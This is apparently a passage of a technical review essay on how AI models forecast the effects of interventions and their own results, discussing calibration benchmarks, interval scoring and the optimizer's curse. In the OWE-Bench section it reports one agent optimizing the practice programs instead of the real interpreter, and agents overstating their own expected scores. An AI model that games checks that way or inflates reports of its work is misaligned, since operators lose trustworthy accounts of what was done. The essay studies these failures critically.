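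The factor of 10 makes the honest interval the best one. Raising the upper end by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the penalty for width, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by 0.1 whenever the outcome is above the interval. Raising it therefore lowers the expected total only while the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

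*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommends showing the interval width, the penalty for forecasting too high and the penalty for forecasting too low separately, because their total can hide a systematic bias. Siddiqui and Perera report only the total, though they also discuss coverage and some average errors.

They calculate the score for each of the 200 sequences and average the results. To combine seconds, percentages and dollars, they divide each score by the standard deviation of that outcome across sequences when the company makes no changes. In their formulas, staff cost depends only on the roster, so it should be the same in every sequence and have a standard deviation of zero. The paper doesn't explain how they scaled it. A model can work out the saving from two fewer staff using the roster and the cost sheet, so if staff cost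 carries much weight, simple arithmetic would improve every model's result.

### An easy baseline

The forecast improvement is a skill score, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the model's average interval score to the baseline's. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and a model that matches the baseline gets 0%. The baseline always forecasts an effect of zero with a zero-width interval, and its average interval score is 10.19.

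The baseline's interval has no width, so it is penalized by ten times the size of every effect. A forecaster who knew the size of each effect but not its direction would give an interval from −1 to 1 for an effect of size 1. That forecaster would score 2, while the baseline would score 10. This is a forecast improvement of 80%, which is more than any model achieved.

A forecaster who knows only the typical size of the effects would also do fairly well. A baseline score of 10.19 means that the average effect is about one standard deviation in size. If the effects followed a bell curve around zero, this forecaster could get an improvement of about 56% by giving the same well-chosen interval around zero every time. Two of the nine ranked models got less than that. The effects probably don't follow a bell curve, so 56% is only a rough guide, but a good part of the models' improvement may come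 just from giving an interval.

### Results for plans and forecasts

The plan's score, called decision value, is the percentage by which the plan reduces total cost compared with making no change. Total cost includes a dollar value for repeat contacts and lost callers.

| Model | Decision value | Forecast improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.7% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.5% | 74% |
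| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3–6.5% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3–6.5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 53% |

The tenth model, Mistral Small, submitted a complete plan and forecasts in fewer than half its runs, and its partial forecasting result was below the baseline. Astra's lead over Sonnet in forecasting and Fable's lead over Haiku both held up when Siddiqui and Perera resampled banks and runs. They did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

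Models that forecast better didn't always plan better. Qwen's plans were worth as much as DeepSeek's, although its forecasts were worse. Luna forecast about as well as Haiku, but in 43% of its runs its plans cost more than making no change. Gemini Flash left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where a change would have helped.

One reason may be that a planner has to find a good option among a huge number, while a forecaster is given a short list. Astra's plans averaged 46 separate changes, mostly small adjustments to the roster, and Luna's averaged five. In half of its runs, Astra beat the best of 540 plans that an automated search had tried in the simulator. Good forecasts for six or eight assigned changes can't show whether a model would think of such a plan.

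Interval coverage also differed greatly between models. The leading forecasters' 80% intervals contained 80% to 100% of the simulated effects, so they were wide enough and perhaps too wide. Haiku's and Gemini Flash's intervals were too narrow, often containing only 11% to 50% of the effects. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that three older small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini, also gave intervals that were too narrow when asked to estimate quantities.

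Coverage is hard to judge here, even with 200 sequences per bank. A voice agent resolves a fixed share of calls at each bank, between 14% and 36%, and the model isn't given the figure. If a model bases its interval on a wrong estimate of that share, the interval may miss in nearly all 200 sequences. The effective sample size is then closer to 14 banks than to 2,800 sequences, so coverage of 100% could easily be luck.

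### Right direction, wrong size

Some of the directions were not obvious. In the simulator, coaching makes more callers hang up because it takes staff off the phones, and the voice agent makes the remaining calls longer. Every model got these directions right on average, but averages over many runs don't show how often individual forecasts had the wrong sign.

All the models overstated three effects:

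| Intervention and outcome | Range of the models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant: handling time | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds shorter | 8.6 seconds shorter |
| Callbacks: average wait | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds shorter | 0.2 seconds shorter |
| Voice agent: repeat contacts | 0.46 to 0.58 points more | 0.10 points more |

The abstract's claim that models overstate the size of each effect goes further than these three results support. A high ratio can also come from a small error. The callback forecasts were up to 27 times too high, but the largest error was about five seconds. Callbacks probably have little effect because hardly any callers face a five-minute wait in a centre where the average wait is under a minute, as in Astra's run above.

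The error for the voice agent matters more. At a centre with 10,000 calls a week, the simulator would add about ten repeat contacts, while the models would forecast about fifty. With a point estimate of 0.5 and a symmetric interval around it, a model can't score better than 0.8 for this effect, while a guess of zero scores 1.0. The models' large overall improvements must therefore come mainly from other effects.

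CivWorldBench shows a similar pattern with a stricter measure, which compares the sizes of forecast and actual effects and gives no credit for intervals. Most of its eleven models forecast the direction of effects better than chance. But nine scored below −0.3 in the benchmark's standard setting, and a forecast of no effect scores 0. The models changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which have little or no relevant effect, as after real ones. Perhaps models tend to forecast an effect for any change they are asked about. RehearsalBench could test this by adding a change with no effect, such as renaming the evening shift.

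Siddiqui and Perera suggest that misleading material from vendors is another cause. Every bank's documents include a note from a voice-agent vendor claiming that the calls left to staff will be 30% shorter. Models can also request vendors' reference figures, which overstate the true effects by a factor of up to about six. This material might explain why the models overestimated the benefits of callbacks and the AI assistant. It explains the voice-agent forecasts less well, as Siddiqui and Perera acknowledge, because a vendor would hardly advertise extra repeat contacts. The models also didn't simply believe the vendor's note, since they correctly forecast that the remaining calls would get longer. Running phase 2 without the vendor material would show how much it contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

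### Effects that the designers assumed

The word "overstated" is justified only if the simulator is right. The effects of staffing, opening hours and routing follow from the simulated queue, which the experimenters checked against real records. Those records are from 1999 to 2003 and contain no AI voice agents or AI assistants, so the experimenters had to assume what these would do. They based some assumptions on published figures. For example, they took the AI assistant's time saving, between 0% and 13%, from a study of customer-support staff. The paper gives neither a source nor a range for the increase in repeat contacts under a voice agent.

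The three shared overstatements all concern interventions of this kind. If the designers had assumed five times as many repeat contacts, the models would have looked accurate. A model that forecasts more trouble from a voice agent than the simulator produces may be right about real banks. Siddiqui and Perera recount that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 jobs, then reversed the decision in August after the staff union reported rising call volumes. One case can't show how large the effect usually is. A separate figure for the forecast improvement on staffing and routing would help, because the ground truth there is much firmer.

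There are also only fourteen banks, and they resemble one another because they all derive from Bank A. Siddiqui and Perera wanted a test set in which different interventions were best at different banks, but staffing changes dominated the best-known plans, and the first batch of candidates failed their rule for a balanced mix.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Siddiqui works for Afterflow Inc., and Perera is an independent contributor. They publish each model's results but keep the simulator, scoring code, banks and descriptions of real changes private, to keep models from learning the answers to future tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the assumed effects and the scaling of staff cost unexamined.

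### The test on 33 real changes

Siddiqui and Perera also had 12 models forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organizations had made. Sixteen came from open-source software teams that adopted AI coding tools, nine from government contact centres, six from randomized workplace trials and two from Bank B. Nine of the models were the ranked ones, and the other three had each made one run per bank in the simulator. The models saw only information from before each change and gave an 80% interval for outcomes such as the change in average wait over the first three months.

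The main danger was that a model's training data might already include the result. For ten of the changes, the experimenters replaced the names and shifted the dates by whole years, keeping the days of the week the same. They disguised the other 23 more heavily, describing the organization in generic terms, giving dates relative to the change and explaining how a product worked without naming it. They also multiplied all counts from a source by a hidden factor between 0.5 and 2, and all durations by another between 0.7 and 1.4. This hid the original numbers but preserved rates, such as the share of callers who hang up.

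In a first check, at least one model recognized 37 of the 38 original candidate changes. But a model can recognize the source of a change without knowing its outcome, so the experimenters asked each model directly about the outcomes and mixed in questions about changes that never happened. They excluded 29 pairs of model and change in which the model seemed to know the result, mostly from published trials.

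The baseline here was harder to beat. It forecast no effect, with an interval that matched the ordinary variation before the change. The models ranked fourth to eighth beat it by 0.98 to 1.18 points on the scaled interval score. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, this baseline scores about 3.5 even when a change has no effect, so these models probably improved on it by a third at most. They improved much more on the zero-width baseline in the simulator, although the changes there were also different.

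#### How closely the rankings agree

The models' ranking on real changes was very similar to their ranking in the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). When two models were compared, the one that did better in the simulator was also the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of pairs. The model with the higher price per output token was the better forecaster in 67% of pairs, and the model ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, was better in 60%.

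The correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92. Almost no resample of the real changes gave a higher value than the estimate, so the true agreement could well be lower. The interval also leaves out any uncertainty in the simulator's ranking. The correlation falls to 0.73 without the two changes at Bank B, the centre whose records Siddiqui and Perera had used to validate the simulator. They fixed their criteria for agreement before the benchmark runs, but settled on the final 33 changes once they knew the benchmark results.

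The evidence that the models differ at all on the real changes is also only modest (p = 0.07). The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but the order in between could easily change with a few more cases.

#### What the agreement might reflect

A model that habitually gives narrow intervals will do badly in both tests, even if its point estimates are good. Suppose two models both estimate an effect of 5 and the true effect is 8. One gives an interval from 3 to 7 and scores 4 + 10 × 1 = 14. The other gives 0 to 10 and scores 10, which is better because lower scores are better. The scores differ only because of the intervals' widths, and this would probably happen with any subject. The models' coverage in the simulator was strongly correlated with their coverage on the real changes (0.78). Siddiqui and Perera accept that a high rank may reflect good judgment of uncertainty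 as much as accurate estimates of effect size.

Both tests collected point estimates, so ranking the models by the absolute error of those estimates could separate the two explanations. If the rankings still agreed, skill at forecasting effect sizes would be a more likely explanation.

General ability could also explain the agreement, since stronger models tend to do better at most things. Price and LMArena rank are weak tests of this explanation. RehearsalBench has no comparison like the one for CivWorldBench, where Li and colleagues found that models' scores correlated more closely with real-world forecasting leaderboards than with a general-capability index.

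Even a perfect match between the rankings wouldn't show that the models can forecast what a change causes, because only the six randomized trials have a control group. For the other 27 changes, the target is the difference between the periods before and after, which includes the effects of everything else that happened. If a contact centre introduced callbacks just as its busy season ended, a model could do well by forecasting the seasonal change.

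Stronger evidence on real effects comes from economics, where researchers often register a trial before they run it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models such registrations and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which reduced the need for disguises. Nearly all the studies were randomized. On 862 questions from 21 papers, Astra's point estimates had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting zero and 0.035 for using the average effect in the other papers. Its 80% intervals contained roughly 80% of the reported effects, and those effects rose almost in proportion to its forecasts, with a slope of 0.86. A few papers with unusually large errors dominate the averages, so the exact size of Astra's lead is uncertain.

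## Agents predicting the results of their own experiments and moves

In RehearsalBench, the experimenters chose the changes whose effects the models forecast. An agent that runs its own experiments or plays a game makes that choice itself, and it tends to try whatever looks most promising. This alone can make its forecasts too high for the options it picks, even if its estimates across all the options are right on average. Agents in two recent studies expected much better results than they got, though picking the most promising options probably explains only part of the error.

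### Predicting a score before writing the code

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had agents follow the steps of the scientific method to design an algorithm that finds DNA motifs, the short recurring patterns where a protein binds. All the agents used GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each iteration goes like this:

1. The agent states a hypothesis about a change to its algorithm and writes down a range for the new score.
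2. It writes the code.
3. A program that the agent can't modify scores the new algorithm on 15 datasets.
4. At the start of the next iteration, the agent compares the result with its prediction and explains any difference.

Smith then removed parts of this procedure to see what each contributed, with ten runs of at least 15 scored iterations for each version. Five versions kept the prediction step:

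| Version | Results inside the predicted range |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 49% |
| Full procedure with an enforced worksheet | 56% |
| One overall score as feedback, no results for each dataset | 59% |
| No running notes on causes | 61% |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 32% |

These percentages are hard to judge because the agents gave no confidence level for their ranges. The full procedure was almost exactly right if the ranges were meant as 50% intervals, but far off if they were meant as 90% intervals. An interval score would also account for the width of the ranges.

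The direction of the misses is more informative, because a forecaster with no bias should miss about equally often on each side, whatever the confidence level. In four of the five versions, most misses were scores below the predicted range, so the agents expected better scores than their code achieved. The misses were evenly split only in the version with the enforced worksheet.

In an earlier and longer search with the full procedure, 17 of about 64 scored changes beat the best version so far. An agent with a similar record that predicts an improvement every time will usually be too optimistic. Every agent could have corrected for this by reading the history of its own results, but Smith found that calibration never improved over a run.

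Comparing predictions with results might help, which would explain the 32% for agents that skipped that step. But these agents also reached their best scores sooner than agents in any other version. Further improvements may have been rarer after that, which would also produce more misses below the range.

### Whether making a prediction helped

Another version left out both the predictions and the agent's notes on what was blocking progress. Its best scores averaged 0.848, compared with 0.803 for the full procedure. Smith concludes that removing the predictions did not hurt performance.

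With ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so it doesn't show that predicting did harm. But predicting is unlikely to have helped much. Given how much the runs varied, removing the predictions probably didn't lower the score by more than about 0.03.

The full procedure is also a poor baseline, because it had the lowest average of all ten versions. Agents that saw only the problem, the scoring interface, the starting algorithm and their last attempt averaged 0.891. Even picking the best of 15 separate attempts, without iteration, would be expected to give 0.846 with about a seventh of the tokens. Removing almost any part of the long procedure might have helped by shortening it. Adding a prediction step to the minimal prompt would be a cleaner test, especially since asking for a forecast first can change what an agent does.

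### Forecasting a hidden score from a finished run

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) asked agents for forecasts after the work was done. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agent can test its work on the cases it is given, but its final score comes from hidden cases. A score of 0 means the agent's solution is no better than the starting one, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result.

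Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. After each run, the experimenters gave the same model the task instructions and the log of the run, in a single call without tools. The model forecast the hidden score, with a median and an 80% interval, and the development score, which is the score the final work would get on the provided cases. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that the hidden cases could differ from the provided ones and asked it for the main risk, which should have encouraged caution. The analysis covers the 21 tasks for which the experimenters could calculate both scores.

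Every model was too optimistic. The average forecast exceeded the average hidden score by 21 points across all models, by 13 for Beam 1.0, the least optimistic model, and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Only 55% of the hidden scores fell inside the 80% intervals, and nearly all the rest (44%) fell below them.

This post-action forecast is easier than the prediction in *The Little Scientist*. Smith's agents had to guess whether code they hadn't written yet would work. The models in OWE-Bench could see what the agent had built, which tests it had run and often what it had scored on them. They mainly had to judge how well the work would perform on other cases. The forecast also came too late to affect the run, whereas an agent that predicts a poor result beforehand may drop the experiment.

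The forecasts were much better at discrimination than at calibration. Choosing among a model's eight attempts by forecast would give 41% of the improvement available from choosing the best attempt in hindsight, compared with 50% when choosing by development score. The forecasts could therefore help an operator choose a version, but not judge whether it is good enough.

### What the development score hides

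Final work scored about 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. Together with the overall error of 21 points, this implies that they overestimated their scores on the provided cases by roughly 9 points and underestimated the drop on the hidden cases by roughly 12.

How far the score dropped depended on how the provided cases were related to the hidden ones:

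| Provided cases | Average drop on hidden cases | Share of the drop that models expected |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points | 55% |
| Different by design | 23.8 points | 27% |

Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that agents can't tell whether their work will hold up. The forecasts had to be too high, and the models had to expect less than half the drop in each of the last two groups. The 55% is just above that limit, so the paper's statement that agents "cannot tell" is a little too strong. The models did expect some drop, though much less than occurred.

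Development scores can be a poor guide to hidden scores. On two tasks, they were 67 to 70 points higher. One task was to develop a method of detecting faulty bearings that works on new machines, and the other was to build a model that fills cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. Every submission to the bearing task got a perfect development score, so that score couldn't rank them. The agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, but the actual averages were 24 to 33.

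Software tasks had a similar problem on a smaller scale. About one attempt in seven passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, and measured its progress only on those programs.

The agents made much the same mistake during the work. An audit of the logs found an estimate of the final score in 89% of runs, and these estimates were on average 25 points too high. If an agent hadn't stated an expectation, the audit used its last measured score, so some of the "estimates" are development results. Where agents knew their development scores, the final scores were 20.4 points lower than those scores and the estimates were 18.5 points too high. In effect, the agents forecast a drop of about two points.

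Half the runs included a warning that the work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the others. Extra checking on the provided cases didn't help either, since it can't reveal a failure that those cases don't trigger. In a follow-up, the experimenters gave agents another hour on two tasks and told some of them to check every change on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted their original work 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better.

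Subtracting 21 points from every forecast would correct the average but not the forecasts for particular tasks, because the drop was close to zero on some tasks and about 70 points on others. An operator would still need to know which kind of task they had.

### Submitting a move and a prediction together

An agent can also predict the immediate result of each action. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six simulated worlds that run on fixed rules. The agent controls one character and has a goal. At each decision point, it submits an action together with a prediction of everything that will change in the world before its next turn, including changes caused by other characters or by processes such as a machine finishing a job. It sees what happened only after submitting both.

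A program compares the prediction with the simulator's record field by field. A predicted change counts as correct only if it names the right property and the right new value. The score, called F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct changes}}{\text{predicted changes} + \text{actual changes}}.$$

If ten properties change and the agent predicts eight changes, six of them correctly, it scores 12/18 = 0.67. It can't do well by predicting every conceivable change, because false predictions increase the denominator.

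The benchmark also includes questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at an earlier point. The simulator runs that alternative to find the answer. These questions matter because an agent may understand the routine moves it prefers much better than the ones it avoids. In other questions, the agent has to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead under a proposed plan.

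| Model | Next interval | Actions not taken | 48 time units ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

GLM 5.3 Flash predicted the next interval better than Qwen 3.8 Flash but did worse on questions about actions not taken, so the two abilities don't always go together. Kimi K3's high score on those questions comes from a single round of testing, and Chen and colleagues treat it as preliminary. No model could reliably predict the more distant future.

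Feedback after each move kept predictions from getting much worse over a run. When the worlds came with only brief descriptions of their rules, accuracy with feedback fell from 0.43 early in a run to 0.39 late in it. When models instead predicted the whole sequence without seeing any results, accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.04. In that format, models could often tell which rules would take effect but not what values the rules would produce.

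These scores measure accuracy, not calibration, because a model can express doubt about a change only by leaving it out. Asking for a probability with each predicted change would make this a calibration test with little extra work. The simulator could then supply ground truth for many forecasts per run, including forecasts about actions the agent rejected.

### Cash forecasts

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) collected forecasts over a longer period. An agent runs a simulated software company for up to 500 days, starting with $1 million, and each week forecasts how much cash the company will have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks of forecasts, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had much lower percentage errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, and they also ran their companies far more successfully.

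The comparison may exaggerate the difference in forecasting ability. An error of $20,000 is 2% of $1 million but 40% of $50,000, so the same dollar error looks much worse when a company is running out of money. Grok 4.20's companies went bankrupt after 36 days on average, close to the dates its early forecasts covered. Unsigned percentage errors also can't show whether the agents were too optimistic, and the forecasts had no intervals to check for coverage.

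### Optimism from choosing the best-looking option

An agent can be too optimistic about the changes it tries even if its estimates are unbiased overall. Say it has $B$ possible changes to an algorithm, all equally good. It estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then tries the change with the highest estimate. Since the changes are equally good, it picks the one with the highest error, so its estimate for that change is too high on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

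With two options and normally distributed errors, the size of the effect is easy to derive. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average error is zero in expectation. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so its average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2/\pi} = 2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Half of that is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. For more options, the answer is the expected maximum of $B$ random errors:

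| Options considered | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ |

This could produce the kind of misses that Smith found. Suppose an agent considers four changes, none of which would alter the score, and the errors in its estimates of their effects have a standard deviation of 0.02. It forecasts that each result will fall within 0.01 of its estimate. If the agent picked a change at random, the result would fall inside that range 38% of the time, and the misses would be split evenly between above and below. If it picked the change with the highest estimate, the result would fall inside the range only 22% of the time and below it 77% of the time.

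The effect is smaller if some options really are better than others. Let their true values have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and let $m_B$ be the number in front of σ in the table. Compared with an option picked at random, the chosen option has

$$\text{predicted gain} = m_B\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}, \qquad \text{actual gain} = m_B\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

If the prediction errors are as large as the true differences between options, half of the predicted gain is real, regardless of the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the actual gain is zero, but the predicted gain still grows with each option added.

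An agent can avoid the problem by moving each estimate towards the average of the options. In this model, it should keep only a fraction $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of each estimate's distance from the average. The ranking stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice but no longer expects too much from it. To find the right fraction, it needs a record of how accurate its estimates have been.

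Real errors can be worse than the normal curve suggests. Smith scored 114 separate attempts from the full prompt on the 15 datasets the agents worked with and on 53 others. When he picked the attempt that scored best on the 15, choosing from more attempts eventually led to a pick that scored lower on the other 53. The attempt that looked best among all 114 had an inflated score and did badly on the other 53, and a larger selection was more likely to include it. Among attempts from a simpler prompt, the pick's score on the other 53 rose as the selection grew and then levelled off.

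### How much of the optimism this explains

Selection can't be the whole cause of overconfidence. In RehearsalBench, models overstated some effects of changes they hadn't chosen. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, the estimators were also far too optimistic about patches that another copy of the model had written.

Selection also seems to be a minor cause of the errors in OWE-Bench. The models forecast all eight attempts at a task, not just the most promising one. Each agent chose which version of its work to submit, often by testing on the provided cases, and this could have inflated its development score. But where the provided and hidden cases were drawn in the same way, the average drop in score between them was only about 2 points on seven of the nine tasks. Choosing among 16 equally good versions would produce an error of 21 points only if the estimates had a standard deviation of about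 12 points.

In a test on designs for concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues directly measured one selection effect. They picked the better of two runs by their hidden scores, which contain a little random variation. This overstated the better run by 0.007 on a scale where 1 is the estimated best attainable result. The effect hardly matters with only two options and such small errors, but an agent that compares dozens of ideas by rough guesses could overestimate its choice by much more.

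### Moves that depend on other players

In games, an agent may also be too optimistic because it fails to account for its opponents' moves. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out simultaneously. The models predicted the next board in records of games between people. They saw either everyone's orders or, as in a real game, only those of the player they were advising.

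| Model | Whole board correct, all orders known | Whole board correct, own orders only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |

Much of the second column comes from quiet phases in which few units move. In the phases when armies move and fight, the trained model, given only its own player's orders, got the whole board right 1.8% of the time. A simple rule that carried out those orders and kept the other players' units in place got it right 1.9% of the time.

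Ni and colleagues report that the models overestimated how often plans would succeed, and were less useful for choosing moves when given only the agent's own orders. Opponents have more reason to block a plan than to help it, so a model that can't predict their moves will tend to overestimate the plan's chance of success. Choosing the plan with the highest forecast adds to this error.

### Telling selection from general overconfidence

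A planner that compares more plans should become more optimistic if selection is the cause. General overconfidence should be there even when it has only one plan to judge. If both are present and the options are equally good, the average overestimate is

$$c + m_B\,\sigma,$$

where $c$ is the general overconfidence. An experimenter who measures the overestimate for several values of $B$ and plots it against $m_B$ can read $c$ from the point where the line meets the vertical axis. If the options differ in quality, the line is less steep, but it meets the axis at the same point.

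An experimenter can have an agent forecast the results of 16 options, then reset the environment to try each one. The average error over all 16 shows general overconfidence. The experimenter can then draw random groups of two, four or eight from the same forecasts and check how far the highest forecast in each group exceeds its result. This is better than giving agents lists of different lengths, because an agent may think less carefully about each item on a long list. The test is easy to run in Diplomacy, because a program can use the game's rules to work out what would have followed from orders that nobody gave.

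If trying every option is impractical, the experimenter can carry out a randomly chosen option in some runs. If the agent's only problem is that it tends to pick options it has overestimated, its forecasts will be right on average for the random options and too optimistic for the ones it picks.

Asking for a new forecast of the chosen option takes even less compute but is less reliable. A second forecast removes only errors that vary between requests. If the model overrates the same idea every time, for instance because of a misleading note in the history, the second forecast will be as inflated as the first.

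### Whether training on predictions improves actions

Asking Smith's agents for predictions had no measurable benefit for them, but he didn't train them. In the Diplomacy study, training improved the predictions. After training on 20,000 recorded examples from each of the study's two settings, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted boards better than GPT-6 Sol. Trained models still had great difficulty when they couldn't see the other players' orders.

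The second setting was Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Ni and colleagues compared the average probability the models gave that a price would stay the same with how often it did. A small trained model matched the observed frequency over all three time periods tested. Untrained models overestimated it, and their error grew with the length of the period. This is a limited check on probabilities, because a constant forecast of the base rate would also pass.

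They also report that models trained to predict results can help an agent learn to act, by generating simulated games for practice or by serving as the starting point for the agent's training. This is better evidence for prediction training than Smith's results are for prediction prompts. But a model trained on thousands of game records also learns what sensible moves look like. To show that learning to predict results helped the agent, an experimenter would have to compare this model with one trained on the same records to copy the players' moves.

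## Forecasting again after the environment is changed mid-run

In the web-service example, the agent lowered its forecast from 0.8 to 0.5 after a hidden change to the database password. To judge that revision, the experimenter needs comparison runs without the change and an estimate of how much the change lowered the actual chance of success.

There seems to be no published experiment in which an acting agent gives numerical forecasts of its success both before and after a hidden change. However, in one benchmark, hidden rules change and agents report what they believe before and after the change, and a robot benchmark has most of the controls such a test would need.

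### Hidden rules that change without notice

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs such as scheduling production in a factory. A run has 12 batches of eight cases. Each case is a set of eight numbers, such as the labour hours an order still needs, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action from three of the eight numbers. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how well every action would do on them.

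After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, Wang and colleagues change the rule without telling the agent. They replace one of the three factors with another and reverse the direction of a second, so that a high value now calls for a stronger action instead of a milder one. The agent states which factors matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end of the run. The experimenters keep these answers out of the later conversation so that they can't influence the agent's actions.

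The first two numeric columns show how often an agent named exactly the right factors, regardless of what it said about their direction. The last column shows how often it gave the same answer both times, including the directions.

| Model | Exact before the change | Exact at the end | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.1% | 18.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.8% | 20.3% | 12.1% |
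| GPT-6 Sol | 38.3% | 17.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.1% | 2.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.1% | 0% | 65.6% |
| All eight models | 23.8% | 7.3% | 36.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B fell from 29.1% to 2.4%, hardly better than picking three of the eight fields at random (1.8%). In more than half its runs, it repeated its old answer, which could no longer be right because one factor had been replaced.

Models identified new factors more often than reversed directions. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of runs, and did the opposite in 4.1%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

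One of GPT-6 Sol's factory runs shows that an agent can miss a reversal despite having evidence of it. Before the change, stronger action was needed when the production line's output was falling, but afterwards it was needed when output was rising. Sol ran two test cases that differed only in the output trend, and the results favoured stronger action when output was rising. But in the next batch, it chose the strongest action for an order on a line with sharply falling output. That earned −0.33, while the best action would have earned 0.50. At the end of the run, Sol correctly named the new factor but still gave the old direction for the output trend.

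The fall in exact answers probably overstates the effect of the rule change. The second answer comes five to seven batches after the change, when the conversation is much longer, and by then a model might describe even an unchanged rule less well. Wang and colleagues ran a version in which the rule never changed, but they reported only decision quality for it. The decisions are firmer evidence of harm. For the six models that had learned something useful, performance dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

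### What stated factors can't show

AdaExploreBench scores stated factors, not probabilities. Its "calibrated accuracy" measures decision quality, rescaled so that random choices average 0 and perfect ones score 100%, and is unrelated to calibration in the sense used here. When Sol reported the old direction at the end of the run, it might have given that direction a probability of 99% or 55%. If its probability had fallen from 99% to 55%, it would have taken in much of the evidence, but its answer would be the same as that of an agent that had not changed its probability at all.

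Other studies come close to filling this gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents in altered environments but asks for their confidence only after they finish the task. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) compares an agent before and after an injected tool failure, but the probabilities are for its next action, not its success. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), 99 human subjects rated their confidence from 1 to 7 every three trials of a gambling task while the experimenters reversed the odds four times.

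The closest match for numerical forecasts is *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), in which a language model reads a long series of random numbers. The first thousand average 300, and then the average jumps to 700. The model's predictions for the next number quickly centred on the new average, but their spread took longer to settle. In the meantime, the model was highly uncertain, which is a sensible response to a sudden change. However, it was only continuing a series, with no task to complete and no chance of success to estimate.

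### Controls from a robot benchmark

A probability version of the test needs runs that differ only in the hidden change. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, built such runs for simulated robot arms that carry out five instructions in a row. The robots make no forecasts, but the controls would suit a test of forecasts too. In each case, a change such as a shifted camera or a moved block affects one of the instructions, and the robot goes through that instruction three times:

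- In the base run, nothing changes.
- In the "pre" run, the change is there when the instruction begins.
- In the "mid" run, the same change arrives while the arm is moving.

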